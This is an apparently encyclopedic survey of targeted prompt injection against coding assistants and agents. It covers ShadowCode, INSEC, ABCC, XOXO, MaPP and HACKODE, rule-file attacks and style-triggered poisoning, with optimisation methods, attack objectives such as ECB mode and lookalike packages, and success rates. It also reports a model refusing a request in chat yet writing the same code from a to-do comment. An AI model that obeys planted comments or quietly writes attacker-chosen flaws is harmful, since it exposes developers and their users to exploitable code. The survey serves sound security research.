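# Target-specific prompt injection against code-generating language models

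## How coding assistants can be steered, and what makes an attack target-specific

A target-specific prompt injection, or targeted injection, is an attack on software that writes code with a large language model. The attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as the comments in a library, and designs it to make the model produce a specific piece of code, such as a weak encryption setting or an import of a package the attacker owns. The rest of the model's output stays normal. In a generic injection, by contrast, the attacker tells the model to abandon the user's task or do something unrelated to it.

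Code completion tools and coding agents are both vulnerable to the attack. A completion tool continues a partly written program inside an editor, usually a line or a function at a time. A coding agent takes a request in plain language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps to complete the task. Both feed the model a lot of material that the programmer did not write and may never have read.

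### What the model receives

A code completion tool has to collect relevant context from a project and send it to the model with each request. GitHub (2023) described how Copilot, its completion product, did this in its early years. Algorithms selected snippets from the current file and elsewhere, ranked and filtered them, and assembled the remaining ones into a prompt. Selection mattered because models fast enough for code completion could then process only about 6,000 characters. The prompt contained the code before the cursor and, after a change called fill-in-the-middle, the code after it. A feature called neighbouring tabs searched every file open in the editor for passages similar to the code around the cursor. GitHub's engineers found that a very low threshold for a match gave the best suggestions, and that even a poor match was better than none. They were also experimenting with retrieval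 from a whole repository, using an index that finds code with a similar meaning.

According to GitHub's *Application card* for its current coding assistant, the tool builds a prompt from the code around the cursor and other context, such as snippets from open tabs, and sends it to a model. The card also recommends using comments to steer suggestions. A programmer who writes "use recursion" above an empty function will tend to get a recursive one. Both design choices improve the product, but they also help attackers. A comment in somebody else's file can enter the prompt even when that file only slightly resembles the programmer's code, and can then influence the suggestion much as the programmer's own comment would.

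A coding agent gathers far more text for its prompt. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, lists the parts of the prompt in order for the company's Codex agent. The prompt begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of base instructions. Codex then adds a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which shell commands run), any developer settings, standing "user instructions" collected from several sources, a note of the working directory, and finally the user's message. The model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these rounds, so file contents and command output may become many times longer than the original request.

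Agents commonly load standing instructions from rule files, which are project files such as AGENTS.md that set conventions for the agent to follow. Programmers often download these files ready-made. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* that a doctored rule file can change which package an agent imports. In Codex, the collected user instructions carry the same role label as the user's typed request, so text planted in one of their sources would have the same standing as that request.

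### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before the model processes the prompt, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as $F(p \| d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the outside data, and $\|$ joins the two strings. In its example, an agent is told to read a bug report and fix the problems in it. Joining the strings does not stop the person who filed the report from putting their own instructions in $d$.

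Vendors try to restore the distinction with role markers, which label text by its source, such as the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles priority over others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but denies that they create a hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the markers' effect. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning, the probes gave an 85% probability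 of reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. In that last case, they gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

The style of the text therefore mattered more than its label. The role markers do leave some trace inside the model, since the probes could not have learned anything otherwise, so Ye and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist there. But the trace is weak, and this affects how often attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

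There is also a theoretical argument that the problem lies in the architecture. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. The word "use" gets the same vector in a system prompt as in a stranger's comment, and no tag records where it came from. Suppose an ideal classifier looks at one internal representation and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

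$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Perfect separation needs a TV of 1. For raw tokens that is impossible, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. For deeper layers, where a token's vector has also absorbed its surroundings, the paper assumes an overlap and does not prove one.

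Pant and colleagues compare the situation to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory. That design allowed buffer overflows, in which an attacker supplies data that the machine runs as code, and engineers needed decades of layered defences to contain them. The comparison is a good one, but the theorem rules out only guaranteed protection and does not address how often attacks succeed. It also covers only decisions to refuse a request, authorise a tool, route a query or write to memory, and not ordinary generated code. A system could get all of those decisions right and still write code that uses the wrong encryption mode.

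### From indirect injection to a chosen line of code

Users mostly typed early prompt injections into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that a third party could inject a prompt without using the chatbot, by planting text where an application would later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. The material that carries the injected text to the model is the channel, which can be a web page, an email or an imported package.

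One study included Copilot among its test systems. An instruction placed in a comment inside a package could affect Copilot's suggestions for as long as the completion engine kept that comment in its context. The attack worked in small examples, but it was very sensitive to the surrounding code and much less effective inside larger applications. The results show only that the attack was possible on a 2023 product.

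Greshake and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who gets a malicious package onto a victim's machine can already run code there, but they argue that malicious comments are harder to detect because they never execute, which leaves manual review as the only way to find them. Injection has a clearer advantage in channels such as web answers and rule files, which don't otherwise let the attacker run code.

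Most of their demonstrations gave the model a malicious side task, such as coaxing the user into revealing a name. They also showed that an attacker can corrupt the main task, for instance by making a search assistant summarise its results wrongly. Targeted injection applies this second approach to programming. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it formally in *TPIA*, an earlier version of the attack now better known as ShadowCode. The attack uses optimised comments to steer a completion, and they describe the attacker's aim as a target position paired with the target code that should appear there.

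Let $X$ be the victim's code, $P$ the injected text and $\Theta$ the model. The target position $Y_T$ is a short run of tokens that the attacker expects to occur in the finished program, such as the opening of a call to an encryption function. The target code $T$ is another run of tokens. The attack succeeds if the output $\Theta(X \oplus P)$, where $\oplus$ joins the two inputs, contains $Y_T$ with $T$ directly after it. Because the position is identified by recognisable code rather than a line number, the attacker can target a place inside a program they have never seen. The same definition extends to agents. In the rule-file attack, the position is an import statement that the task would normally require, and the target code is the name of the wrong package.

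### The encryption helper

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a function that encrypts customer records before saving them. The project uses a third-party library, and the assistant includes some of that library's comments in the prompt.

Encryption of this kind usually works on fixed-size blocks, and a setting called the mode determines how the blocks relate to one another. ECB, the simplest mode, encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks of customer data therefore produce identical encrypted blocks, and anyone who obtains the file can see patterns in the data. Other modes mix in something that varies, which hides the repetition. In one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, the position is the opening of the cipher call and the target code is the argument that selects ECB.

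In the generic version of the attack, a comment in the library contains an instruction to ignore the request and reply with a poem about the sea. In the targeted version, the comment only makes the model more likely to choose ECB mode.

A programmer who gets a poem instead of code knows at once that something has gone wrong, and loses perhaps a minute. The ECB helper is harder to notice because it has a sensible name, encrypts and decrypts a record correctly, and passes a simple test. A colleague who later spots the mode will probably assume the assistant made a mistake. That assumption is plausible because, even with nothing planted, the three models that Yang and colleagues tested produced the attackers' target code in between 8% and 15% of completions on average.

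The poem conflicts with the user's request, and vendors train models to settle such conflicts in the user's favour. The ECB comment doesn't conflict with the request, because the programmer asked for encryption without specifying a mode. The function call needs a mode, and a good assistant should take a library's comments on encryption into account when choosing one. If the programmer had specified a different mode, there would be a conflict again. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection: its internal representation may correctly mark the text as outside data, or it may merely match the text to an attack pattern from training, such as a request for a file of secrets. A comment about cipher modes bears little resemblance to such patterns.

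An input filter can look for phrases that cancel earlier instructions or for material unrelated to programming. The targeted comment may contain neither. It could read like documentation or, if the attacker produced it by optimisation, like a short string of nonsense, which is suspicious but contains no readable command. An output filter that compares the reply with the request would catch the poem but pass the helper. Output checks can still work if they examine the code for known weaknesses, and according to GitHub's card, Copilot's filters block insecure code as well as offensive content. However, such a check needs a rule for the particular flaw, which the attacker chooses.

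### What attackers want written

Yang and colleagues assembled 13 objectives. Three are simple: ECB mode, the obsolete SSL 3.0 protocol, and a command that wipes the file system. The other ten are the types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, that rank highest for vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in the real world. Some, such as memory errors, arise only in C and C++, so the 13 objectives yield 31 cases across Python, Java and C/C++. Wang and colleagues add another objective, the attacker's own package, which could lead to data theft.

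| Objective | Example | When the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A named weakness | Code that uses memory after releasing it (CWE-416), or passes unchecked input to the operating system (CWE-78) | When someone exploits the deployed program |
| An insecure protocol or setting | ECB mode, or a connection over SSL 3.0 | When someone obtains or intercepts the data |
| An attacker's dependency | An import of a package named almost like numpy, a common numerical library | When the package is installed or first runs |
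| A destructive call | A command that deletes files | The first time the code runs |
| Data leakage from the finished program | A package that copies records to an outside server | While the program is in use |

Some of these objectives are easier to reach or hide than others. ECB mode is easy to insert because the encryption call needs a mode argument anyway. A deletion command has no natural place in most programs, and Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to fit coherently into the surrounding code even though it is short. Its effect is also noticeable the first time the program runs, whereas a use-after-free bug can remain in a product for years. A harmful dependency is easier to hide because it adds only one import line to the generated program, and the harmful code is in a package that the reviewer may never open.

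### Steering the code and steering the agent

A completion tool can only propose text, and according to GitHub's card, a file doesn't change until the user accepts a suggestion. A coding agent can do more because its tool calls modify the machine it runs on, as Bolin notes. An attacker can therefore use injected text to target the agent's actions during the session or the code it leaves behind.

Ye and colleagues tested the first possibility. They gave an agent a shell and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. An attack counted as successful if the file left the machine. The plain form of this injection succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on five of the six models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. The attack did not require anyone to run a generated program, and its success did not depend on the summary.

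Targeted injection leaves its result in the program, so the harm may come months later, on a server the agent never had access to and under permissions it never held. This matters for defence because many of the controls around agents govern actions. A sandbox limits what a shell command can touch, and an approval prompt lets the user stop a command before it runs. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the agent's own shell tool, and tools from other providers must supply their own limits. An external policy engine, one of the designs that Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem, decides which tools the model may use. An agent that saves a file containing the wrong cipher mode breaks none of these rules, because saving files is its job.

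The categories can overlap. Agents often test the code they have just written by running it, and if that code imports the attacker's package, the package may execute in the same session. A sandbox would limit the immediate damage, but the import would still be in the program when the programmer deploys it.

### Poisoned models and degraded output

Weak encryption was already a common goal of another type of attack, poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data or weights so that it misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used only code formatting as the trigger. They further trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, to write vulnerable code if the program in the prompt followed the layout rules of Yapf, an automatic formatter for Python.

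For improper input validation (CWE-20), the static analyser CodeQL found the flaw in 94.9% of the poisoned model's completions when the trigger formatting was present and in 3.2% when it was absent. The original model produced the flaw in 1.9% of completions on the same triggered prompts. On scripts from real repositories, the poisoned model's figures were 90.9% and 5.8%. The prompts contained no planted text, and the trigger formatting was harmless to a clean model. In targeted injection, the model is clean and the cause is in the prompt. Searching the project for suspicious text could therefore expose an injection but not a poisoned model. Switching to another model removes the poison, but an injection may well work on the new model too.

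The two papers disagree about which threat is more realistic. Yang and colleagues argue that developers generally get their models from reputable companies, which leaves a poisoner little opportunity. Tran and colleagues expect developers to download specialised models from public hubs, where anyone can publish one. Each is probably right about a different population, since subscribers to a commercial assistant never handle the weights and people who host their own models do. An injection can reach both groups. Some people also use "poisoning" to mean planting text in a store of documents that a model searches, but this involves no training, so it is injection under the definition above.

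Some attacks act through the prompt but have no particular target. Yang and colleagues cite work by Jha and others, who slightly changed the names of functions and variables to lower code models' CodeBLEU scores, which measure how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. Any drop in performance counts as success. A function that fails to run inconveniences the programmer, who will notice it, but gives the attacker no foothold.

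Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of attack could hardly be made precise, because it works by weakening the model's understanding of the program. A targeted attack needs the model to understand the program well enough to recognise the right position and write working code there. Their results loosely fit this idea. CodeGemma-7b produced the target code least often without an attack and most often under attack, at 86.6% on average, which they attribute to its stronger use of context. That explanation remains a guess, because they tested only three models and the other two were close, at 82.0% and 84.9%.

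## INSEC: steering a completion service through queries alone

ShadowCode, Yang and colleagues' attack, finds its comments through a gradient-guided search, which uses a model's weights to estimate which changes to a comment would make the target code more likely. Companies that sell code completion keep those weights private, so an attacker targeting a commercial service has to find the right comment another way. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes INSEC, an attack that uses only queries and first appeared online in August 2024. The attacker adds a short comment on the line above the cursor, which makes the completion engine more likely to write code with a particular weakness. The attacker finds the wording by sending the engine requests and checking the code that comes back.

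In INSEC, the attacker picks a type of weakness, such as SQL injection, and any completion that contains it counts as a success. This target is looser than an exact string of code at an exact position.

### What the attacker has to control

A completion request consists of the code before the cursor, $p$, and the code after it, $s$. The engine $G$ returns a completion to go between them. INSEC requires a function $f$ that alters the request before it reaches the engine, so that the victim unknowingly uses $G(f(p,s))$ instead of $G(p,s)$. The function simply adds the same comment to every request, whether or not the programmer is working on security-related code.

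To show how an attacker could get into that position, Jenko and colleagues built a plug-in for the editor Visual Studio Code. It finds the GitHub Copilot extension on the victim's computer and adds a few lines to its source code. The comment never appears in the editor. An attacker could also intercept requests to the service, or offer a wrapper around a commercial model and alter the requests there. The researchers did not try any of this on real users.

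This assumes a lot of access. A malicious plug-in can run any command that the user can, so the attacker could already steal files or install other malware, and the objection that Greshake and colleagues faced about malicious packages is stronger here. The attacker still gains vulnerable code that remains after the plug-in is gone. An extension that can edit requests could presumably edit the suggestions too, but the attacker would then need software that can insert a flaw into unfamiliar code, whereas INSEC uses the completion engine to do this.

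An attacker who can only publish a package is much worse off. They can put the same comment in their library, but it reaches the model only if the completion tool selects that passage, and it then sits among the library's code instead of directly above the cursor. Jenko and colleagues compared seven positions on StarCoder-3B, a small open-weight model, and found that the line above the cursor gave the best balance between making completions vulnerable and keeping them functional. INSEC's success rates are for a comment that always reaches the model in that position, so they are not an estimate of how often a comment in a published package would work.

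### Searching without gradients

The search starts from a pool of candidate comments. Some are random tokens, and one is a note that marks the code as needing a security fix. Others come from comparing a secure and an insecure solution to the same task. The tokens that differ, such as the name of a hash function, go into a comment that recommends the insecure version or advises against the secure one. For weaknesses caused by failing to clean user input, the comment can imply that the input has already been cleaned. The attacker can also generate candidates by showing the engine a program that already contains the weakness and asking it to fill in the comment above the vulnerable line.

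The attacker then scores every candidate by its vulnerability rate on a small set of training tasks,

$$\mathrm{vulRate}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(p,s)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}(p+c+s)\big]\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of tasks, $c$ is a completion, and $\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}$ is 1 if the finished program contains the weakness and 0 if it doesn't. In practice this means sampling 16 completions per task and counting the bad ones. A full security analysis of each completion would be too slow during the search, so simple rules written for the weakness in question do the counting.

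The attacker keeps the 20 best comments in the pool. In each round, the attacker copies every comment and replaces a random number of tokens in each copy with random tokens from a vocabulary. The attacker then scores the copies alongside the originals and keeps the best 20. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker chooses the winner using a separate set of tasks, which guards against picking a comment that works only on the training tasks.

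Without a gradient to indicate which replacements are likely to help, the attacker tries them blindly and measures the effect using only the engine's output. Blind search is practical because the comments are short. On StarCoder-3B, one token was too few, but five did about as well as 40, and performance fell at 80. The attacker also doesn't know how the target engine divides text into tokens, so Jenko and colleagues used the vocabulary of another code model. General-purpose vocabularies worked badly.

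Good starting points did much of the work. On StarCoder-3B, the best initial comments already produced vulnerable code about half the time, and the search improved on that. How much it added varied a great deal between weaknesses:

- In a Go program that generates encryption keys, a plain initial comment made CodeLlama-7B choose an insecure key length in every completion. The search kept that comment unchanged.
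- In a Python program that serves files, the search raised the success of an initial comment on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 65% to 96%. It kept the name of the insecure function and replaced the words around it with tokens that have no obvious meaning.
- In a C program that allocates too little memory, no initial comment got above 14% on StarCoder-3B. The search reached 63% from a random string that had not even been the best in the initial pool, which is a good argument for keeping a pool.

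Most of the finished comments mix ordinary words and code with symbols, emojis and letters from other alphabets, and would make little sense to a human reader. The attack worked about as well without these unusual characters. When the researchers restricted the search against GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to ASCII characters, the vulnerability rate was 73.1%, compared with 72.5% without the restriction.

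### How often it worked

Jenko and colleagues tested INSEC on 16 types of weakness (CWEs), including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak encryption and the use of memory after its release, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++. They had 12 completion tasks for each weakness and used eight for the search and its tuning, leaving four. The main results therefore cover 64 tasks, with 100 completions per task. They used CodeQL to identify vulnerable completions, and a manual check of 50 cases found its classification correct in 98%.

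The engines were StarCoder-3B, three sizes of its successor StarCoder2, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. The vulnerability rate rose by around 50 percentage points across these engines, and by up to 60. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct went from 22% without the comment to between 73% and 76% with it, depending on the experiment. On CodeLlama-7B, the rate passed 90% for more than a third of the weaknesses, including several the model had almost never produced before. The rate rose for all but two weaknesses, which were already common in the model's normal output.

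For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the search cost at most $5.80 per weakness at the prices of the time. For the open-weight models, it took about six hours on a rented graphics processor, which cost roughly $6 to $12. One countermeasure the researchers suggest is blocking accounts that send long runs of near-identical requests. An attacker can avoid this by developing the comment on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for the target, and not querying the service until the attack begins. Comments developed on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate from 22% to 55% and 59%, respectively, so most of the effect carried over.

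Attackers can also combine comments, each of which targets a single weakness. Four comments on consecutive lines gave high vulnerability rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct with little loss of correctness. With all 16 comments, the rate was still almost twice the no-attack baseline.

### Why the rest of the code has to work

The comment is sent with every request, and most requests have nothing to do with security. It must not make ordinary completions noticeably worse, or the programmer would switch the tool off or look for the cause. The vulnerable completion also has to work, because a programmer who sees a function fail its tests will rewrite it and may remove the flaw.

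To measure how much the attack reduced functional correctness, Jenko and colleagues removed single lines from solved programming exercises, asked each engine to restore them, and ran the exercises' tests. The largest loss was just under 22% of an engine's original pass rate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot lost almost nothing. On a benchmark built from real repositories, the suggested lines became about 8% less similar to the originals on average.

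The researchers conclude that stronger engines preserve more correctness, probably because they can ignore the comment where it is irrelevant, and they worry that future models will be even easier to attack. The trend is not very smooth. In a check on C++ and JavaScript exercises, StarCoder2 kept 89.5% of its pass rate at 3 billion parameters, 87.0% at 7 billion and 94.6% at 15 billion. Preserved correctness also reflects how well the attack hides rather than how often it succeeds.

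The exercises that test correctness are not the tasks that test security, so the figures show that a compromised engine remains useful in general, but not that its vulnerable completions run properly. Measuring security and correctness separately has misled people before. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited three methods for making models write safer code and found that 37–60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work. The same could be true of some outputs counted as vulnerable, although a flaw that consists of one wrong argument or function name will usually leave the program running.

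### How well the results have aged

INSEC attacked the June 2024 version of Copilot and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a 2023 model that the researchers chose because it was the most capable OpenAI model that still offered plain completion. Neither result is strong evidence about a service in late 2026. The later studies by Tessa and by Munir test related comments, rather than INSEC's own strings, on other models.

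Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, used no search. They put plainly worded insecure instructions into code comments and gave them to ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7–5.1% on ordinary coding tasks. This comparison is less controlled than INSEC's because the ordinary tasks were different programs, not the same programs without the comment, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Still, rates that high suggest that the search is mostly a refinement for small open models. Instruction tuning made little difference, with base models averaging 86.5% and instruction-tuned models 84.5%.

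They did not measure any closed models, but they describe one case from July 2026 with a much newer system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It refused a direct request for code that let user input set administrator attributes, then wrote that code when the request appeared as a to-do comment in an unfinished program. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a model that refuses a request in conversation may still fulfil it during completion.

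Tessa and colleagues tested models that had been hardened against writing insecure code. Their attacks changed only the material around the task, for instance by turning a comment that recommends input validation into one that advises against it. Under these attacks, only 3–17% of outputs were both secure and functional. The remaining outputs include broken programs as well as insecure ones, so the result is evidence that the hardening is fragile, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get insecure code that works.

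### ABCC: a language model writes the comment

Zhao and Geng (2025), in *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, largely replace INSEC's search with a language model. Their attack, ABCC, assumes the attacker has the same control over the victim's requests as in INSEC. In their worked examples, they give a model a program containing the vulnerable lines and ask it to write a comment to go above them. They then remove the vulnerable lines, leave the comment, and let the completion engine fill the gap. The comment reads like ordinary documentation, and the method resembles one of the ways INSEC produces its initial comments.

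On 12 CWEs, the share of vulnerable completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 18% to 68%. This is an increase of 50 percentage points, or 277.7% in relative terms, which Zhao and Geng mislabel as absolute. Their attack looks about as strong as INSEC for much less effort, but the evidence is weaker. The request in their examples also includes an instruction that the code must relate closely to the comment above, which adds pressure that a normal completion request wouldn't contain. They relied largely on language models to judge which completions were vulnerable, and they report no figures for their claim that the code kept working.

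One of the paper's examples shows the problem with using language models to judge whether code is vulnerable. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct found no clear vulnerability in the program completed under attack, while GPT-4 found several possible ones. GPT-4 also found several in the version completed without the planted comment, so the example doesn't show that the comment changed anything.

### XOXO: no comment and no instruction

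The attack in *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) plants no comment. The attacker, who can commit changes to a shared project, renames variables, functions or parameters. The program behaves exactly as before, and the change looks like harmless tidying to a reviewer. The new names then enter a colleague's prompt as context and change what the assistant writes. XOXO is short for "cross-origin context poisoning", although the attack does not tamper with training data.

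The researchers demonstrated this on Copilot in a web application. The attacker shortened the name of a setting related to raw database queries. When the victim later asked for a search feature, Copilot put the user's input into the database query without cleaning it. Copilot had not made this mistake under the old name. The attack also worked when the setting was in a different file. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub and believe it has since fixed this particular case.

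To find such names automatically, the attacker tries renamings and measures the model's confidence in each answer as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. If no single renaming produces a bad answer, the attacker combines the ones that lowered confidence most, since renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. The method still uses only queries, but the service must return token probabilities. GPT 4.1 returned them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did not, so the researchers tried renamings on it without this guidance.

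The security test included only programs that were correct and secure before the attack. An attack succeeded if the new program passed every functional test but failed a security test. This closes the gap in INSEC's evidence, since the same program has to both work and be vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 50% of these programs for GPT 4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Those percentages come from very few programs. The published baselines fit a benchmark of 25 tasks, so the counts would be six of twelve programs for GPT 4.1 and four of ten for Claude.

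XOXO also takes more effort to target. An INSEC comment works across many programs, but the XOXO search must be repeated for each one, and it took more than 4,000 queries on average to get a vulnerability from either commercial model. The XOXO attacker has to predict what a colleague will ask for and reproduce the context that the assistant will gather. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a renaming found in one context may not work in another.

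In the cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, attacks through changed names were more precise than Yang and colleagues had expected. The attacked model completed the task and left out only a safety check, such as one for line breaks in a web header. But the search accepted any weakness it found, and it found 17 types, so the experiments don't show that an attacker can choose one in advance. The Copilot demonstration does show this, though only for a single case.

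Štorek and colleagues say that an attack like this is not prompt injection, and they contrast XOXO with attacks that insert explicit malicious instructions. On this view, injection means that a model mistakes outside data for a command. A renamed variable contains no command, and the model correctly treats it as data, but it goes wrong because its output depends too much on details that shouldn't matter. Researchers have long called such inputs adversarial examples. The distinction matters in practice because a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still read the variable name and could still make the mistake.

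The argument for counting these attacks as prompt injection is that the attacker plants text in material the assistant will read, and the assistant then writes the code the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues' formal definition of targeted injection requires nothing more and never mentions instructions. It is also hard to separate instructions from other text. An INSEC comment can be a plain recommendation, a false hint that someone has already cleaned the input, or a string of symbols that no reader could call an instruction. ABCC's comments only describe code. If all of these count as injection, a misleading variable name is not very different.

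The broader answer fits targeted injection better because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a string of emojis is an instruction. It covers the Copilot demonstration, in which the attacker sought and obtained one specific flaw. It excludes most of the XOXO benchmark results because the search in those tests would accept any bug or weakness.

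## MaPP and HACKODE: instructions in prompts and in consulted web answers

*MaPPing Your Model* (Heibel and Lowd, 2024) tested an attack called MaPP (Malicious Programming Prompt) on the commercial chat models of the time, two years before Munir and colleagues tested a similar approach, using plainly worded comments, on small open models. MaPP adds fewer than 500 bytes of ordinary English to a programming request. An attacker could do this by editing an assistant's system prompt, tampering with a tool it uses, or planting the text in a document it retrieves. HACKODE and ImportSnare, both published in 2025, rely on planted documents alone, so they work only if the assistant retrieves the document.

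### MaPP: plain instructions in the request

Heibel and Lowd wrote three general-purpose prompts. In the first, they told the model to fix the seed of the random-number generator, which makes supposedly random values predictable. In the second, they told it to add code that prints details of the system the program runs on. In the third, they told it to add a list that doubles in length each time the function runs, until the machine runs out of memory. These flaws fit into almost any Python function, so the researchers could test them on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. They ran each model on every problem ten times under each prompt and ten times without an attack.

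The paper describes seven models, and its full results add two versions of Gemini 1.5. The last column of the table shows how often each model wrote the requested flaw, averaged across the three prompts.

| Model | Passed tests, no attack | Passed tests, memory-leak prompt | Wrote the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 32.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.8% | 60.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 52.8% | 85.5% |
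| Claude 3 Sonnet | 69.8% | 59.9% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71.7% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 65.1% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.6% | 68.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 70.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 80.9% | 99.0% |

The memory leak prompt reduced correctness the most because a leak requires several lines of code in the right places. The other two prompts reduced it only slightly for most models. GPT-4o passed slightly more tests with them than without, but the difference could be noise.

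Heibel and Lowd conclude that the models best at HumanEval are also best at following malicious instructions, but the table only weakly supports this. Seven of the nine models wrote the flaw at least 97% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a trend, and GPT-4o, the best at programming, ranks fifth for compliance. The pattern depends on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's low score comes largely from the memory-leak prompt, where it often failed to define the list, which shows a lack of skill rather than a refusal. The safer conclusion is that greater ability gave no protection in 2024. The stronger models also tended to keep more of their code working, although Claude 3 Opus lost more correctness to the memory leak than the weaker Haiku did.

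The setup also favoured the attacker. Heibel and Lowd put the planted text inside the user's message, just before the task, so the model could not distinguish it from text the user had written. They acknowledge that a real prompt would be more crowded. They recommend training models to give less weight to instructions from uncontrolled sources, but such training could not have helped in their own test, because the planted instruction was part of the user's message.

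The general flaws are also easy to spot in a code review. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to induce specific weaknesses in 16 programming scenarios covering eight CWEs: poor input validation, path traversal (letting a user reach files outside the intended folder), operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection, unsafe loading of serialised data, loose file permissions and hard-coded passwords. They wrote an instruction for each scenario, usually with an excuse such as speed, compatibility with old systems, or a promise to fix the code later.

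The models wrote only a few vulnerable programs without these instructions. With them, every model produced the requested weakness in at least 75% of scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. Each figure comes from a single attempt per scenario, and the researchers did not check whether these programs worked. Still, the experiment shows that no model's safety training reliably stopped a polite request that gave a reason. Most of the instructions would be reasonable in some project, so identifying an attack would require knowing who was asking and why.

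### HACKODE: a correct answer with a string in it

*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes HACKODE, an attack that uses the web answers coding assistants consult. Suppose a developer asks about an obscure graphics error that the model can't answer, so the assistant searches Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and adds a promising answer to the prompt. The attacker wrote that answer. Its code is correct, which should help it rank well, but one of the code comments contains a meaningless string of about 33 tokens. When the model adapts the code, it introduces a small error. Here, the program copies one number more than its buffer can hold, which overwrites neighbouring memory.

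The attacker controls only the answer. The developer words the question, and the assistant's makers choose the instructions to the model and the template that arranges everything into a prompt. A string tuned to one combination of question, instructions and template may fail on another, so Zeng and colleagues collected many versions of all three. They had language models rephrase the questions, took instructions from existing applications and generated more, and copied the structure of popular templates. Combining ten versions of each would give 1,000 prompts.

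The search for a string then has two phases. It starts with one fixed prompt and a string of random symbols plus the fragment that distinguishes the flawed code from the correct code. At each step, the attacker computes how far the model is from writing the flaw and uses the gradient to find token replacements that should bring it closer. The attacker tries a batch of single-token changes, keeps the best one, and repeats until the model produces the flaw consistently.

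The next phase makes the string less dependent on that prompt. In each round, the attacker draws $k = 3$ random combinations of template $T_i$, instruction $I_i$ and question $Q_i$, and chooses changes to the string $S$ that reduce the total loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(M(T_i, I_i, Q_i, R \odot S),\, v\big),$$

where $M$ is the model, $R \odot S$ is the posted answer with the string inserted, $v$ is the flawed code, and $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller the more likely the model is to write $v$. A change that helps with one wording but hurts with the others gains little. The search stops only when three newly drawn prompts all produce the flaw, or after 500 steps. It took 179 steps on average.

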